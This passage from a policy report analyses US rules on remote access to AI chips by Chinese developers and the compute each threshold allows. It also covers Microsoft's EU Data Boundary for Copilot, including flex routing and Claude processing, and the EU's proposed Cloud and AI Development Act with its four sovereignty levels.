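The same document formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had added an export control on the weights of certain advanced "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private, in order to control trained models as well as chips. BIS never enforced the rule, so its removal changes little in practice, but it deletes the only export classification written for model weights.

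This leaves US policy focused on the computing used to train a model. A developer that trains a model in Malaysia can copy the weights home over the internet, and nobody can retrieve them afterwards, so any control on the chips has to work before or during training. The January 2026 conditions for selling H200s to China are a partial exception, because they restrict who may receive the weights.

### What fits under 12 million TPP

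Because TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, a chip that supports several number formats has a different product for each, and the highest one counts. For an H100, as for an H200, this is about 15,800, so the number of H100s at the threshold is

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips**

A chip training a model in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 760 chips perform about 3 × 10¹⁷. At that rate, they would need nearly 13 months to complete 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for the most closely regulated models. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years.

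The GB300 is closer to what Chinese developers now want. Nvidia advertises about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for each chip, which gives a TPP of about 60,000 and puts the threshold at 200 chips. The chips come in racks of 72, so a data centre could give Chinese customers remote access to two full racks without a licence, but not three. The table compares the two chips at the threshold, again at 40% of peak.

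| | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of one chip | about 15,800 | about 60,000 |
| Chips at the threshold | about 760 | 200 |
| Time for 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit | 13 months | 19 months |
| Time for 10²⁵ operations in 8-bit | 6 months | 10 months |
| Time for 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit | over 10 years | 16 years |
| Time for 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit | 5 years | 8 years |

The newer chips are slower in this comparison because their high TPP reflects their 4-bit speed, which most training does not use. A developer that could train entirely in 4-bit arithmetic would complete 10²⁵ operations on the 200 chips in about three months, and 10²⁶ in under three years.

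In either case, a cluster at the threshold is far too small to train a leading model. GPT-6 Astra, at an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, would take 760 H100s about 50 years even in 8-bit arithmetic. The threshold also covers much smaller customers than the abandoned reporting plan would have, since a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes nearly 40 times as many chips. Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts of capacity from a single landlord. If each chip and its supporting equipment use about 2 kilowatts, that would power some 9,000 chips, at least 11 times the threshold.

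But a customer with 760 H100s can do much besides train a leading model from scratch. The chips could adapt an existing model with 10²³ further operations in about four days, or answer a large number of users' requests. BIS wants to limit the running of advanced models as well as their training, but this threshold does much less to limit running them. A cyberattack or fraud campaign that uses an existing model may need only a few machines.

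### Does it slow Chinese developers?

For training a model, renting a chip is about as good as owning one. If the US has good reason to keep the best chips from Chinese developers, that reason seems to apply wherever the chips are. BIS says it is concerned that the models could help with weapons, espionage and cyberattacks, and a model trained in Johor is as useful for these as one trained in Shanghai.

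Early reports suggest that the rule will have some effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot who said that the usual six months between its major releases could stretch to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters in November, but one person said the new rule could delay it into 2027.

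These accounts come from unnamed people and describe a complete loss of access, but Moonshot may get a licence or stay under the threshold at several sites. Z.AI's release was also delayed partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. In the meantime, Z.AI released a smaller, 750-billion-parameter model that it says matches models about three or four times the size. More efficient designs like this one would let Chinese developers do more with the chips they have, though the company's own comparison is not strong evidence.

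The rule may also help Chinese chipmakers in the longer term. A developer that can't rent Nvidia chips has to adapt its software to inferior Chinese ones, which gives their makers money and experience. The prospect of a doubled release interval suggests that Moonshot cannot easily switch yet. In five years it might be able to, and the US would then have no control over its hardware and would learn little about its training runs. Egan and Heim opposed a ban on renting partly for this reason. BIS could still keep some of the oversight they wanted by granting licences on condition that the operator reports large training runs.

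### The cost to other countries

Malaysia has a lot to lose from the rule. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*), and some of the projects depend on demand from Chinese companies. Investors and lenders are now reassessing the risks. Malaysia has no vote on the rule, but its companies need American permission to buy the chips or to serve certain customers from their own data centres.

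In practice, Malaysia has gone along with the US. After Washington blacklisted seven companies in late November, including Megaspeed, Malaysian authorities advised data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them services, as CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports. Within days, the data centre owner DayOne told lenders that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, the tenant with 18 megawatts, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). A landlord can evidently put pressure on a cloud company without seeing what runs on its machines.

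American companies could lose sales too. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) raised the general problem of lost foreign business in its comments on the 2023 controls. How much Nvidia loses this time depends on whether other customers take the chips, which so far seems likely. The price of renting a B300, another recent Blackwell chip, fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour. That is a modest drop, given that a large group of customers faced losing access that month. Data centres in the region have also begun to approach American clients. At $7.19 an hour, the operator of 200 such chips would need to replace at most about $12.6 million a year in revenue.

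### Enforcement and unlinked sites

The Megaspeed case gives reason to doubt that BIS can enforce the rule well. Commerce became suspicious in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but the blacklisting came 17 months after that. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly complained that Commerce had been late to act. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. BIS has to enforce the new rule, though it says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. How vigorously it does so may depend on the state of relations with China at the time.

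An operator's checks also depend on finding out who owns a customer. Megaspeed alone had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). A company with local directors and undisclosed Chinese backing would be harder to recognise. The "knowledge" test covers an operator that ignores warning signs, but not one that a customer has deceived.

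Even an honest customer might stay below the threshold by spreading its work over unlinked sites. For example, a Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s in each of ten data centres owned by different companies. Each site would supply about 11 million TPP, so none would need a licence if BIS counted them separately. Together, the 7,000 chips could complete 10²⁵ operations in about six weeks, compared with 14 months for the chips at one site.

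To train one model on all of them, though, the developer would have to connect the sites and regularly combine their training results. BIS could argue that this makes them linked, but the definition seems to be written for a single operator's network, and ten separate operators might not know about each other. Slow connections would also leave the chips idle some of the time. Answering users' requests is much easier to spread out, because each site can run its own copy of the finished model without contacting the others. The answer-generating part of reinforcement learning can be spread out in the same way. The threshold is therefore most effective against conventional training in one place, and developers now use a growing share of their computing for other work.

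BIS could reduce the problem by adding up a customer's use across all data centres, whether linked or not. It would then need reports from every operator, as in the earlier proposals for finding split training runs. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the counting method to be key issues.

### Bills in Congress

Congress may give Commerce a firmer legal basis for regulating remote access. The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would extend export controls to cover it. Commerce could then regulate a rental even if no chip moved and nobody needed a new shipment. Under the present rule, "future export restrictions" may not much worry an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

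The bill had passed the House but was not yet law when the rule appeared in November, ABC News reported. Senators had proposed other measures, including tracking chips after export and letting Congress review licences for sales to China. In early December, Congress was also considering stricter chip controls for its annual defence bill, according to the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

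## Microsoft's EU Data Boundary and where an AI assistant processes data

Cloud customers in Europe tend to worry about where their data goes, and cloud companies have responded by promising to keep it nearby. One of the broadest promises is Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, under which the company commits to store and process business customers' data in the European Union and the four countries of the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland).

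Microsoft announced the EU Data Boundary in 2021, before it sold an AI assistant for office work. Its assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, is now built into Word, Outlook and its other office programs. Copilot has to find the right files, send extracts from them to a language model, and run that model on chips that may be busy. The model may also belong to another company. Any of these steps can take data out of Europe, even if the original file stays on a disk in Dublin.

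### What the boundary covers

According to Microsoft's change log, the boundary began in January 2023 with the content that customers put into Microsoft's services. Microsoft added personal data in system logs a year later, and support records in February 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Eligible customers get the commitment in their contract at no extra cost.

Microsoft's *Overview of the EU Data Boundary* commits the company to storing and processing content and log data within the boundary, but for support records it commits only to storage there. These commitments do not cover companies that buy Multi-Geo, an option for keeping different employees' data in different countries, so a multinational gives them up if it wants this finer control over storage.

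### One request through Copilot

Suppose a city official in Utrecht asks Copilot to summarise last month's complaints about a housing company. The prompt first goes to a program called the orchestrator, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*. Copilot uses an index of the city's documents to search the emails, chats and files that the official has permission to open. A language model then receives the prompt and the relevant passages and writes the answer. Microsoft stores the conversation.

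| Step | What stays inside the boundary | What may leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot finds emails and files | The documents and the index | A web query, if the city lets Copilot search with Bing |
| The model processes the prompt and passages | The whole request, if Copilot uses a model and chips in Europe | The whole request, if Copilot uses chips or a model elsewhere |
| Microsoft stores the conversation | The prompt and the answer | Limited data with names replaced by codes |
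| Microsoft looks for attacks and abuse | Logs kept for running the service | Coded logs, mostly to the US; in rare cases, customers' content |
| Staff repair the service or help the customer | The stored content and most support records | Whatever staff abroad open; the titles of support cases |

Running the model is the hardest step to keep local. In a July 2023 online question session that Meenah_Khosraw (2023) posted, a Microsoft employee wrote that requests from the EU stayed within the boundary and that the model processed customers' data only in memory. Microsoft has since made exceptions to the boundary for busy periods and for models from Anthropic.

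Microsoft also sends some logs abroad to look for attacks. It first replaces names and account details with codes, which the law calls pseudonymisation. The logs are still personal data, because someone with the right information can restore the names. Microsoft's *Continuing data transfers that apply to all EU Data Boundary Services* gives the example of an account that logs in from two distant regions within a short time, which suggests a stolen password. An analyst with only the European logs would see one ordinary login. The same problem would arise if someone misused an AI model through accounts in several regions, so a very strict residency rule could make misuse harder to detect. Microsoft benefits from the exception, but the argument for it is good.

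If Copilot breaks down and the city asks for help, Microsoft may store the title of the support case outside Europe, along with the description if the case goes to the engineers who build the product. In rare cases, staff abroad may need to open customers' content to repair the service. They use restricted computers that keep none of the data. Customers of many services can also switch on Customer Lockbox, which generally requires their approval before staff open any content. Microsoft acknowledges that European privacy law treats this remote access as a transfer, even though the data stays in a European data centre.

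### When access counts as a transfer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. A transfer is simplest when the European Commission has decided that the destination protects personal data adequately. Without such a decision, the sender usually has the recipient sign standard contract clauses that the Commission has approved.

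Clauses alone may not be enough, since a contract does not bind a foreign government with legal power to demand the data. In July 2020 the EU's highest court, in its Schrems II ruling, struck down the arrangement that then covered many transfers to the US. The standard clauses remained valid, as Microsoft (2021) explained to customers, but senders now have to check that the destination's laws do not make them ineffective. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion over its transfers to the US, a record penalty that TechRepublic's *Landmark EU Data Boundary for Microsoft Cloud is Complete* mentions as background to Microsoft's promise. Later that year the Commission approved a new arrangement for American companies that sign up to it. One reason to keep data in Europe is that, if a court struck down this arrangement too, companies with data in the US would again have to find another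 legal basis quickly.

The GDPR does not define "transfer". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators to agree common positions, says a transfer occurs when one organisation makes data available to another outside the European Economic Area (EEA), including by remote access. An employee who opens a file on a business trip outside the EEA does not transfer it, because no second organisation receives it. But an Irish subsidiary does transfer the file if it lets engineers at its parent company outside the EEA read it. It makes sense to count remote access because someone who can read data on a screen can also copy it, and may be subject to local authorities wherever the data is stored.

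Ireland's Data Protection Commission applied this reasoning to TikTok in May 2025. TikTok had stored European users' data in the US and Singapore, and staff in China could read some of it remotely. The regulator treated this remote access as a transfer to China. Because TikTok relied on standard clauses, it had to show that the data had protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, and the regulator found that it had failed to do so. TikTok's own assessment had identified Chinese laws, including those on counter-terrorism and espionage, that differ materially from EU standards, but TikTok had not properly addressed the possibility that the Chinese authorities would use them to get the data.

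The fine was €530 million, with €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for not telling users clearly about them. The regulator also gave TikTok six months to bring its processing into compliance or stop the transfers. TikTok appealed and argued that the decision largely ignored newer safeguards, including European data centres and an outside security firm that monitors access, and that China had never asked it for European users' data. That last argument does not address the regulator's finding that TikTok had not shown the data was protected if China did ask.

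The case also showed that even a regulator with legal powers depends heavily on what a company knows, and is willing to disclose, about its own systems. During the inquiry, TikTok told the regulator that it did not store European users' data in China. In April 2025 it admitted that it had found some there.

Some remote access remains legal under the decision. If a Microsoft engineer in the US opens the Utrecht official's files, that is a transfer, but the 2023 arrangement covers it. If the engineer works in a country without an adequacy decision, Microsoft has to rely on the clauses and be able to show that the clauses are effective there. Sending a prompt abroad for a few seconds of processing is also a transfer, even if the foreign data centre stores nothing.

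### Processing within one country

Some customers want their data to stay within one country, not just within Europe. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it would offer in-country processing of Copilot requests in 15 countries. The UK was among the first four, and Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland were due to follow in 2026. At the time, Microsoft already offered in-country storage in 27 countries.

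Microsoft's promise applies only "under normal operations". A provider can store a second copy of a file in the same country fairly cheaply, but to guarantee processing there, it has to keep enough AI chips for the busiest hour, plus spares for breakdowns. A smaller country has fewer users to share those chips.

### Routing at busy times

The same shortage affects Europe as a whole. Suppose European offices need 10,000 chips at ten in the morning, but only 4,000 on average over the day. To process every request in Europe, Microsoft has to keep 10,000 chips there, and most will sit idle at night unless it uses them for something else. If it can send a fifth of the morning's requests abroad, it needs only 8,000 in Europe. Chips in America are likely to be idle then because it is still night there.

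In spring 2026 Microsoft introduced flex routing, which can send European customers' Copilot requests to the US, Canada or Australia at peak times. Microsoft says that conversations remain stored in Europe, apart from limited pseudonymised data, and that periods of rerouting are usually short. Australia has no adequacy decision from the European Commission, so transfers there need another legal basis, normally standard contractual clauses.

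Flex routing is on by default for EU and EFTA customers who joined after 25 March 2026. Microsoft planned to switch it on for many older customers from 17 April, according to the notice in itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA*. schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing* adds that large businesses, schools and public bodies might have it off by default. An administrator can turn it off at any time, and Microsoft then commits to keep the processing inside the boundary even at peak times. Many customers therefore now have to opt out to get what Microsoft originally promised.

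### Claude inside Copilot

Copilot originally ran on OpenAI's models in Microsoft's own data centres. Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude in September 2025. *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) quotes a Microsoft warning that data sent to Claude went "outside all Microsoft‑managed environments and audit controls". Microsoft's data protection terms and residency commitments did not apply to that data.

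On 7 January 2026 Anthropic became a subprocessor for Microsoft, meaning a company that Microsoft engages to handle data it processes for its customers. The GDPR requires a processor such as Microsoft to bind its subprocessors to the same data protection duties, and the processor remains liable to the customer if a subprocessor fails to meet them. Microsoft says subprocessors may use the data only to provide the service, and it publishes a list of them so that customers can follow changes.

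The contract had improved, but the processing still took place outside Europe. In June, Directions on Microsoft (2026) described requests going from Microsoft's cloud to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mainly in the US. A question typed into a Microsoft program in Utrecht could pass through three American companies. Microsoft left Claude off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK, and excluded it from the EU Data Boundary and the single-country promises.

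From 4 May Microsoft turned Claude on by default in some of its office programs, with the processing still outside the boundary, according to the notice in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*. On 5 November the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) that Claude's processing for European customers would move inside the boundary by the end of the year. He wrote that the general Claude setting was still off by default. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft would turn this setting on from 9 December for every EU and EFTA customer that had not made a choice.

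| Setting | EU and EFTA | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Flex routing | On for newer customers and many older ones | Not offered |
| Claude in Word, Excel and PowerPoint only | On for newer customers, processed outside the boundary; option ends on 9 December 2026 | Same default and end date |
| Claude throughout Copilot | Off until 9 December, then on; processing due to move inside the boundary | Off until 9 December, then on; processed in the US |
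| Claude models that require data retention | Off | Off |

Customers who have explicitly turned Claude off keep that choice. erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026) puts the start of the move in early December, but Lamanna promised the move only by the end of the year. European administrators should therefore check that the processing has moved before they rely on it being within the boundary.

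British customers get the new default, but not the change in where data is processed. In *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*, Constantin (2026) points out that leaving the setting untouched means opting in. If a British organisation chose Copilot because Microsoft promised processing in the UK, and then didn't check the settings for a month, its staff would be able to send requests to the US.

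Microsoft's terms for Claude also vary between its products. In July, InfoQ (2026) found that Foundry, Microsoft's service for developers who build applications on AI models, had no European data zone for Claude and that Anthropic was an "independent data processor" there. Automatic checks could also send flagged content to Anthropic for review. A consultant said that a large Dutch bank did not allow its staff to use Claude through Foundry for this reason.

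### Who keeps the prompts

Microsoft has said that it checks Copilot prompts for abuse automatically and in real time, without human review. Anthropic goes further for its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5, by keeping prompts and answers for 30 days, or for up to two years if its software flags a breach of the usage policy, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. There is a good safety reason to keep them, because some misuse shows up only across many requests.

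When a European customer uses Anthropic's models, Anthropic stores the data outside the customer's agreement with Microsoft, so that agreement's data protection terms do not cover it. Microsoft leaves these models off everywhere until an administrator turns them on.

On Amazon's Bedrock, by contrast, AWS keeps and reviews Fable 5 traffic itself, so a customer who mainly wants to keep prompts from the model's developer is better off using Bedrock, at least for these models. Bedrock customers also have to allow routing to other regions, whereas Microsoft turned on flex routing for many customers. But Microsoft keeps most stored Copilot data in Europe even when it is processed outside Europe, and AWS does not do the same with the prompts it retains.

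### What keeping data in Europe achieves

The GDPR does not generally require companies to keep data in Europe, and Lamanna says the boundary goes beyond current rules. But a European regulator can more easily inspect a data centre on its own territory or enforce an order against the company that runs it. Banks, hospitals and public bodies may also have stricter rules of their own. The Dutch bank could have been satisfied with Claude's answers and Anthropic's security but still unable to use the service because of where the processing took place.

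The location of data does not determine who can read it, as the TikTok case showed. A company has to control access through permissions, logs and contracts, or through special hardware that hides requests from the operator.

Keeping data within the EU Data Boundary does not determine whether anyone trains a model on it. Microsoft separately promises not to use Copilot customers' data to train foundation models (the large general models that services like Copilot run on). Without such a promise, a company could train a model in Dublin on files that had never left Ireland, then copy the weights to Virginia, along with any passages the model had memorised.

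Local processing also makes the models harder to secure. To process requests in Europe, the operator needs a copy of the weights there. If Microsoft processes requests within each of 15 countries, it needs at least 15 copies of every model it offers on those terms, and someone could steal the weights from any data centre that holds a copy.

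## The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act and the reach of foreign law

An American court can order a company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in Dublin or Frankfurt. Residency commitments such as Microsoft's do not prevent this. The US government can also forbid American companies to serve a particular customer.

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a regulation called the *Cloud and AI Development Act* to reduce both risks. It would sort cloud services into four levels by their exposure to foreign control and set which levels public bodies may use. It would also speed up the building of data centres.

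### What the CLOUD Act allows

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that the warrant did not reach data in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress settled the matter in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. The act requires providers of communications and remote computing services to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States.

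Under the US CLOUD Act, federal, state and local investigators seek data stored abroad with the same kinds of orders they already used for data in the United States. They need a stronger case for orders that reveal more. A subpoena is enough for basic account details, such as a name and payment method. For other records, such as who wrote to whom, investigators need a court order, which requires specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. For the contents of emails and files, they normally need a warrant, which requires probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. A court can also temporarily forbid the provider from telling the customer about the order.

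The US CLOUD Act reaches widely because it covers data that a company "controls". An American parent may control data held by its Irish subsidiary if it can obtain the data in practice. A European company that does enough business in the US may also have to comply. The law covers stored files as well as messages, so it probably covers the weights of a model that a European customer has adapted and keeps on an American provider's machines. The Act does not oblige a provider to decrypt data it cannot read. This protects customers who hold the only key, but it helps little with an AI service on ordinary chips, which cannot keep data encrypted while processing it.

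A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow an order. The CLOUD Act adds a specific ground for this, which applies if the customer is neither American nor resident in the US and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has a data agreement with the US. The provider has 14 days to object, and the judge then weighs the interests of both countries. Britain and Australia have such agreements. The EU opened talks on one in 2019, but none is in force, so a provider holding Europeans' data has to rely on the vaguer principle that courts should respect foreign law. Under the GDPR, a foreign court order alone is not a sufficient reason to send personal data abroad, so a provider could have to break either US or EU law.

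Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act separately allows American intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' communications from American providers without a warrant for each person. This power was central to the Schrems II ruling.

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without the French authorities' agreement. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened. He also said that Microsoft contests requests it considers unfounded and tries to redirect investigators to the customer.

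Any company subject to the CLOUD Act would have to give the same answer as Carniaux if it were truthful, though newspapers treated his as an admission. His assurance that it had never happened is harder for outsiders to check, because courts can impose secrecy.

### The prosecutor's email

The other fear is that an American company might have to stop serving a European customer. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first target. Such sanctions normally prohibit American companies from supplying services to the people under them.

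In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. But Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. The two accounts are compatible if Khan was disconnected while the rest of the court kept its service. It is still unclear whether Microsoft, the court or both decided to disconnect him.

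The effect of sanctions on individuals is less disputed. The US sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, in August 2025, and he has described losing his accounts with several American companies. The court's plan to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package, became public in October 2025.

Disclosure and disconnection need different remedies. Encryption can stop a provider from revealing a file, but the customer still loses the service if the provider has to close the account. A customer that runs its own copy of a program can keep working after the supplier leaves, at least until it needs an update or a spare part.

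### Four levels of assurance

According to the Commission, European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Three non-European companies hold over 70%. The Commission therefore wants to use public purchasing to favour services that foreign governments cannot easily reach.

The table summarises the main criteria for each level, which come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) and, for level 4, from Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington. To qualify for a level, a service must also meet the criteria for all lower levels.

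| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The provider itself | An outside auditor | An outside auditor | An outside auditor |
| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed | Allowed if the provider prevents foreign access and disruption | Barred, unless the Commission has approved the country | Barred |
| Staff | May work abroad in some roles | In the EU | EU citizens, in the EU | As level 3 |
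| Technical support | May come from abroad, with safeguards | Only from within the EU | From EU residents; no foreign-controlled contractors | As level 3 |
| Software | No special checks | Full list of components; checks on foreign software | As level 2 | Provider controls every component |
| Security certificate | None required | "Substantial" | "Substantial" | "High" |

At every level, the provider must have a legal base in the EU and keep its equipment and customers' data there, though a public body can explicitly ask for an exception. Level 1 also excludes foreign-controlled providers whose home country makes them report software flaws to the government before anyone is known to have exploited them. This exclusion is probably aimed at China, which has had such a law since 2021.

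Level 2 matters most to the American companies. A provider under foreign control has to show that it prevents foreign states from getting customers' data, interrupting the service or making the provider apply their sanctions. An American parent company cannot promise to disobey an order, though it can promise to fight one. A strict auditor might therefore accept only technical barriers that leave the parent unable to read the data or stop the service, while a lenient one might accept a separate European subsidiary with European managers. The Commission would later settle some of this in further rules on how to carry out audits.

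In its introduction to the proposal, the Commission says the "sovereign" versions of cloud services that companies already sell "do not address the core sovereignty issues". But Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, argue that level 2 would still allow such arrangements with the large American providers. They seem to be right about the text, since the Commission could have excluded foreign-controlled companies from level 2 by using the wording it wrote for level 3.

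European companies can face foreign orders too. In 2025 an Ontario court upheld an order requiring the French provider OVHcloud to give Canadian police customer data stored outside Canada, although French law restricts direct answers to such requests. The draft addresses this risk at level 2 by requiring European providers to stay legally, technically and organisationally separate from any foreign subsidiary.

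At level 3, the Commission could approve a foreign country that meets six conditions in Article 18 (the annex wrongly refers to Article 19). The country must have an adequacy decision under the GDPR, an open cloud market and equal access for European providers to its public contracts. It must also have no laws that could force a provider to cut off service, release data in conflict with EU rules or withhold the latest technology. The US would struggle to meet several of these conditions because of the CLOUD Act, its sanctions and its export controls. The ban on laws that make providers apply sanctions could also exclude many friendlier countries, except where the sanctions are also legitimate under European law. Warso and Irion worry that the Commission might instead approve a country under political pressure after the Act has passed. They want a public consultation and a published assessment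 before any approval.

### Who assesses a service and who has to use it

For level 1, a provider signs its own statement of conformity. A national authority then checks the statement, but small and medium-sized providers are recognised automatically. For the higher levels, the provider chooses and pays an independent auditor, whose fee may not depend on the outcome. The provider must have the result reviewed every year.

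The authority in the country where the provider has its main establishment then has 60 days to assess the evidence, and the other member states have another 60 days to object. If they cannot agree, the Commission decides. Microsoft and Google run much of their European business from Ireland, and Amazon's cloud division does so from Luxembourg, so the authorities of two small countries would probably assess the three largest providers. Those authorities would have to be willing to refuse companies that employ many of their citizens.

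All public bodies would have to use at least level 1. Within a year of the Act's entry into force, and every two years after that, each member state would assess which public activities help preserve "public order" and need level 2, 3 or 4. Such activities could be in defence, policing, justice and border control, or in fields such as energy, transport and health. Member states would consider how sensitive the data is and what would happen if a foreign state obtained it or the service stopped.

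Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that member states keep authority over the assessment. Under the draft, though, the Commission could set a level itself if it thought a country's choice inadequate. A public body that needs to change provider would have up to 12 months to do so.

Warso and Irion say that about 70% of public activities would stay at level 1. They want to drop the public-order test, or at least define it broadly. The Commission probably chose the test with trade law in mind. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement limits discrimination against foreign bidders, but allows measures that are necessary to protect public order. The EU would have trouble using that exception to justify requiring level 3 for a town's library catalogue.

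Private companies in important sectors may carry out similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later require some of them to do so. Financial regulators have their own, more direct powers over cloud companies.

### AI services and data centres

The four levels apply to cloud services. A managed model service probably counts as one, because the draft reuses a broad definition that covers on-demand access to shared computing. But the criteria cover little about the model itself, and don't include who trained it, how it behaves or who holds copies of its weights.

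The draft leaves unclear whether a model's weights count as software. It takes its definition from another EU law, which describes software as computer code, whereas weights are numbers that code uses. If weights are software, a provider may need to control the model's development, as well as the programs that run it, to reach level 4. Otherwise, a European provider could reach level 4 with a model trained entirely in America or China.

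From level 2 upwards, nobody may use data generated by using the service to train an AI system that a foreign company operates. Warso and Irion point out that this wording does not clearly cover everything a customer uploads, and does not expressly stop providers from training their own models on customers' data within the EU. They would forbid all such training unless the public body agreed to it. Data protection law already restricts some of these uses, but it does not cover confidential documents without personal data.

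When public bodies buy innovative cloud services and AI systems, they would also have to consider how much a bidder contributes to European technology. The Commission suggests giving this at most 15 points out of 120, which could decide a close contest but would not make up for a poor offer. For example, a European bidder with all 15 points could beat an American bidder with none despite scoring 14 points lower on everything else.

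The draft also provides funding and computing power for European AI. Projects to build leading models could get priority access to public supercomputers if at least three member states take part and pool computing time. The EU would at least match their contribution, as far as its own capacity allows.

The Commission aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. That means growth of 17% to 25% a year, far slower than the recent growth of the world's AI computing, although better chips also contributed to the worldwide growth. Countries where companies are building data centres would have to choose at least one "acceleration zone", prepare a general permit for the whole zone, and decide on each remaining application within 12 months. The zones would not have to favour European companies, so the Act could speed up building by the American providers whose market share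 it is meant to reduce.

### A ministry with health records

Suppose a health ministry wants a language model to summarise patients' records for emergency doctors. Health is on the list of sectors, the data is very sensitive, and a sudden loss of service could delay treatment. The government decides the work needs level 3. The table shows the highest level that each of four possible services could plausibly reach.

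| Service | Highest plausible level | Remaining foreign influence |
|---|---|---|
| An American cloud's ordinary service in a European region | 1 | US courts can order disclosure; sanctions can end the service |
| The American company's separate European cloud, with staff in the EU | 2, if the auditor accepts its safeguards | The parent company is still subject to US law |
| A European-owned operator running American cloud software | 3 | The American supplier can stop updates |
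| A European cloud with its own software and an open-weight model | 3, or 4 if it controls every component | The chips are probably American |

The ministry can therefore choose between the last two, but it still has to pick a model. If the ministry picks an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, the operator can download and run it without further permission. The strongest models are closed, so to run one the operator would need a licence from an American developer. If the developer only supplied a copy, as model developers do on Amazon's Bedrock, the operator might treat the developer as a software supplier. If the developer also helped run the service or checked prompts for misuse, it would look more like a subcontractor. Level 3 bars foreign-controlled subcontractors as well as foreign-controlled providers.

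If the closed model were much better at finding dangerous drug interactions, the ministry might have a good medical reason to prefer it. The draft allows exceptions when no recognised service is a reasonable alternative, when an earlier tender attracted no suitable bids, or when the cost would be disproportionate. Ministries could use the first exception often for AI, because they can always claim that nothing else matches the newest model. Whether the authorities accept that claim will depend on what they count as a comparable service.

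The ministry would also have little time. If the Act took effect on 1 January 2028, the government would have to finish its risk assessment by 1 January 2029, and the ministry might have to move its records by the end of that year. A provider that started its application only after seeing the assessment would need an audit and then about four months for official approval, even if nobody objected.

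None of the four levels covers hardware. The ministry's European cloud could qualify for level 4 while running on Nvidia chips, even though the US could refuse to license the next shipment. Warso and Irion want the assessment to include critical hardware. At present, that would probably mean no service able to run a large model could reach level 4, because Europe has no comparable chips.

### SecNumCloud and American technology under European control

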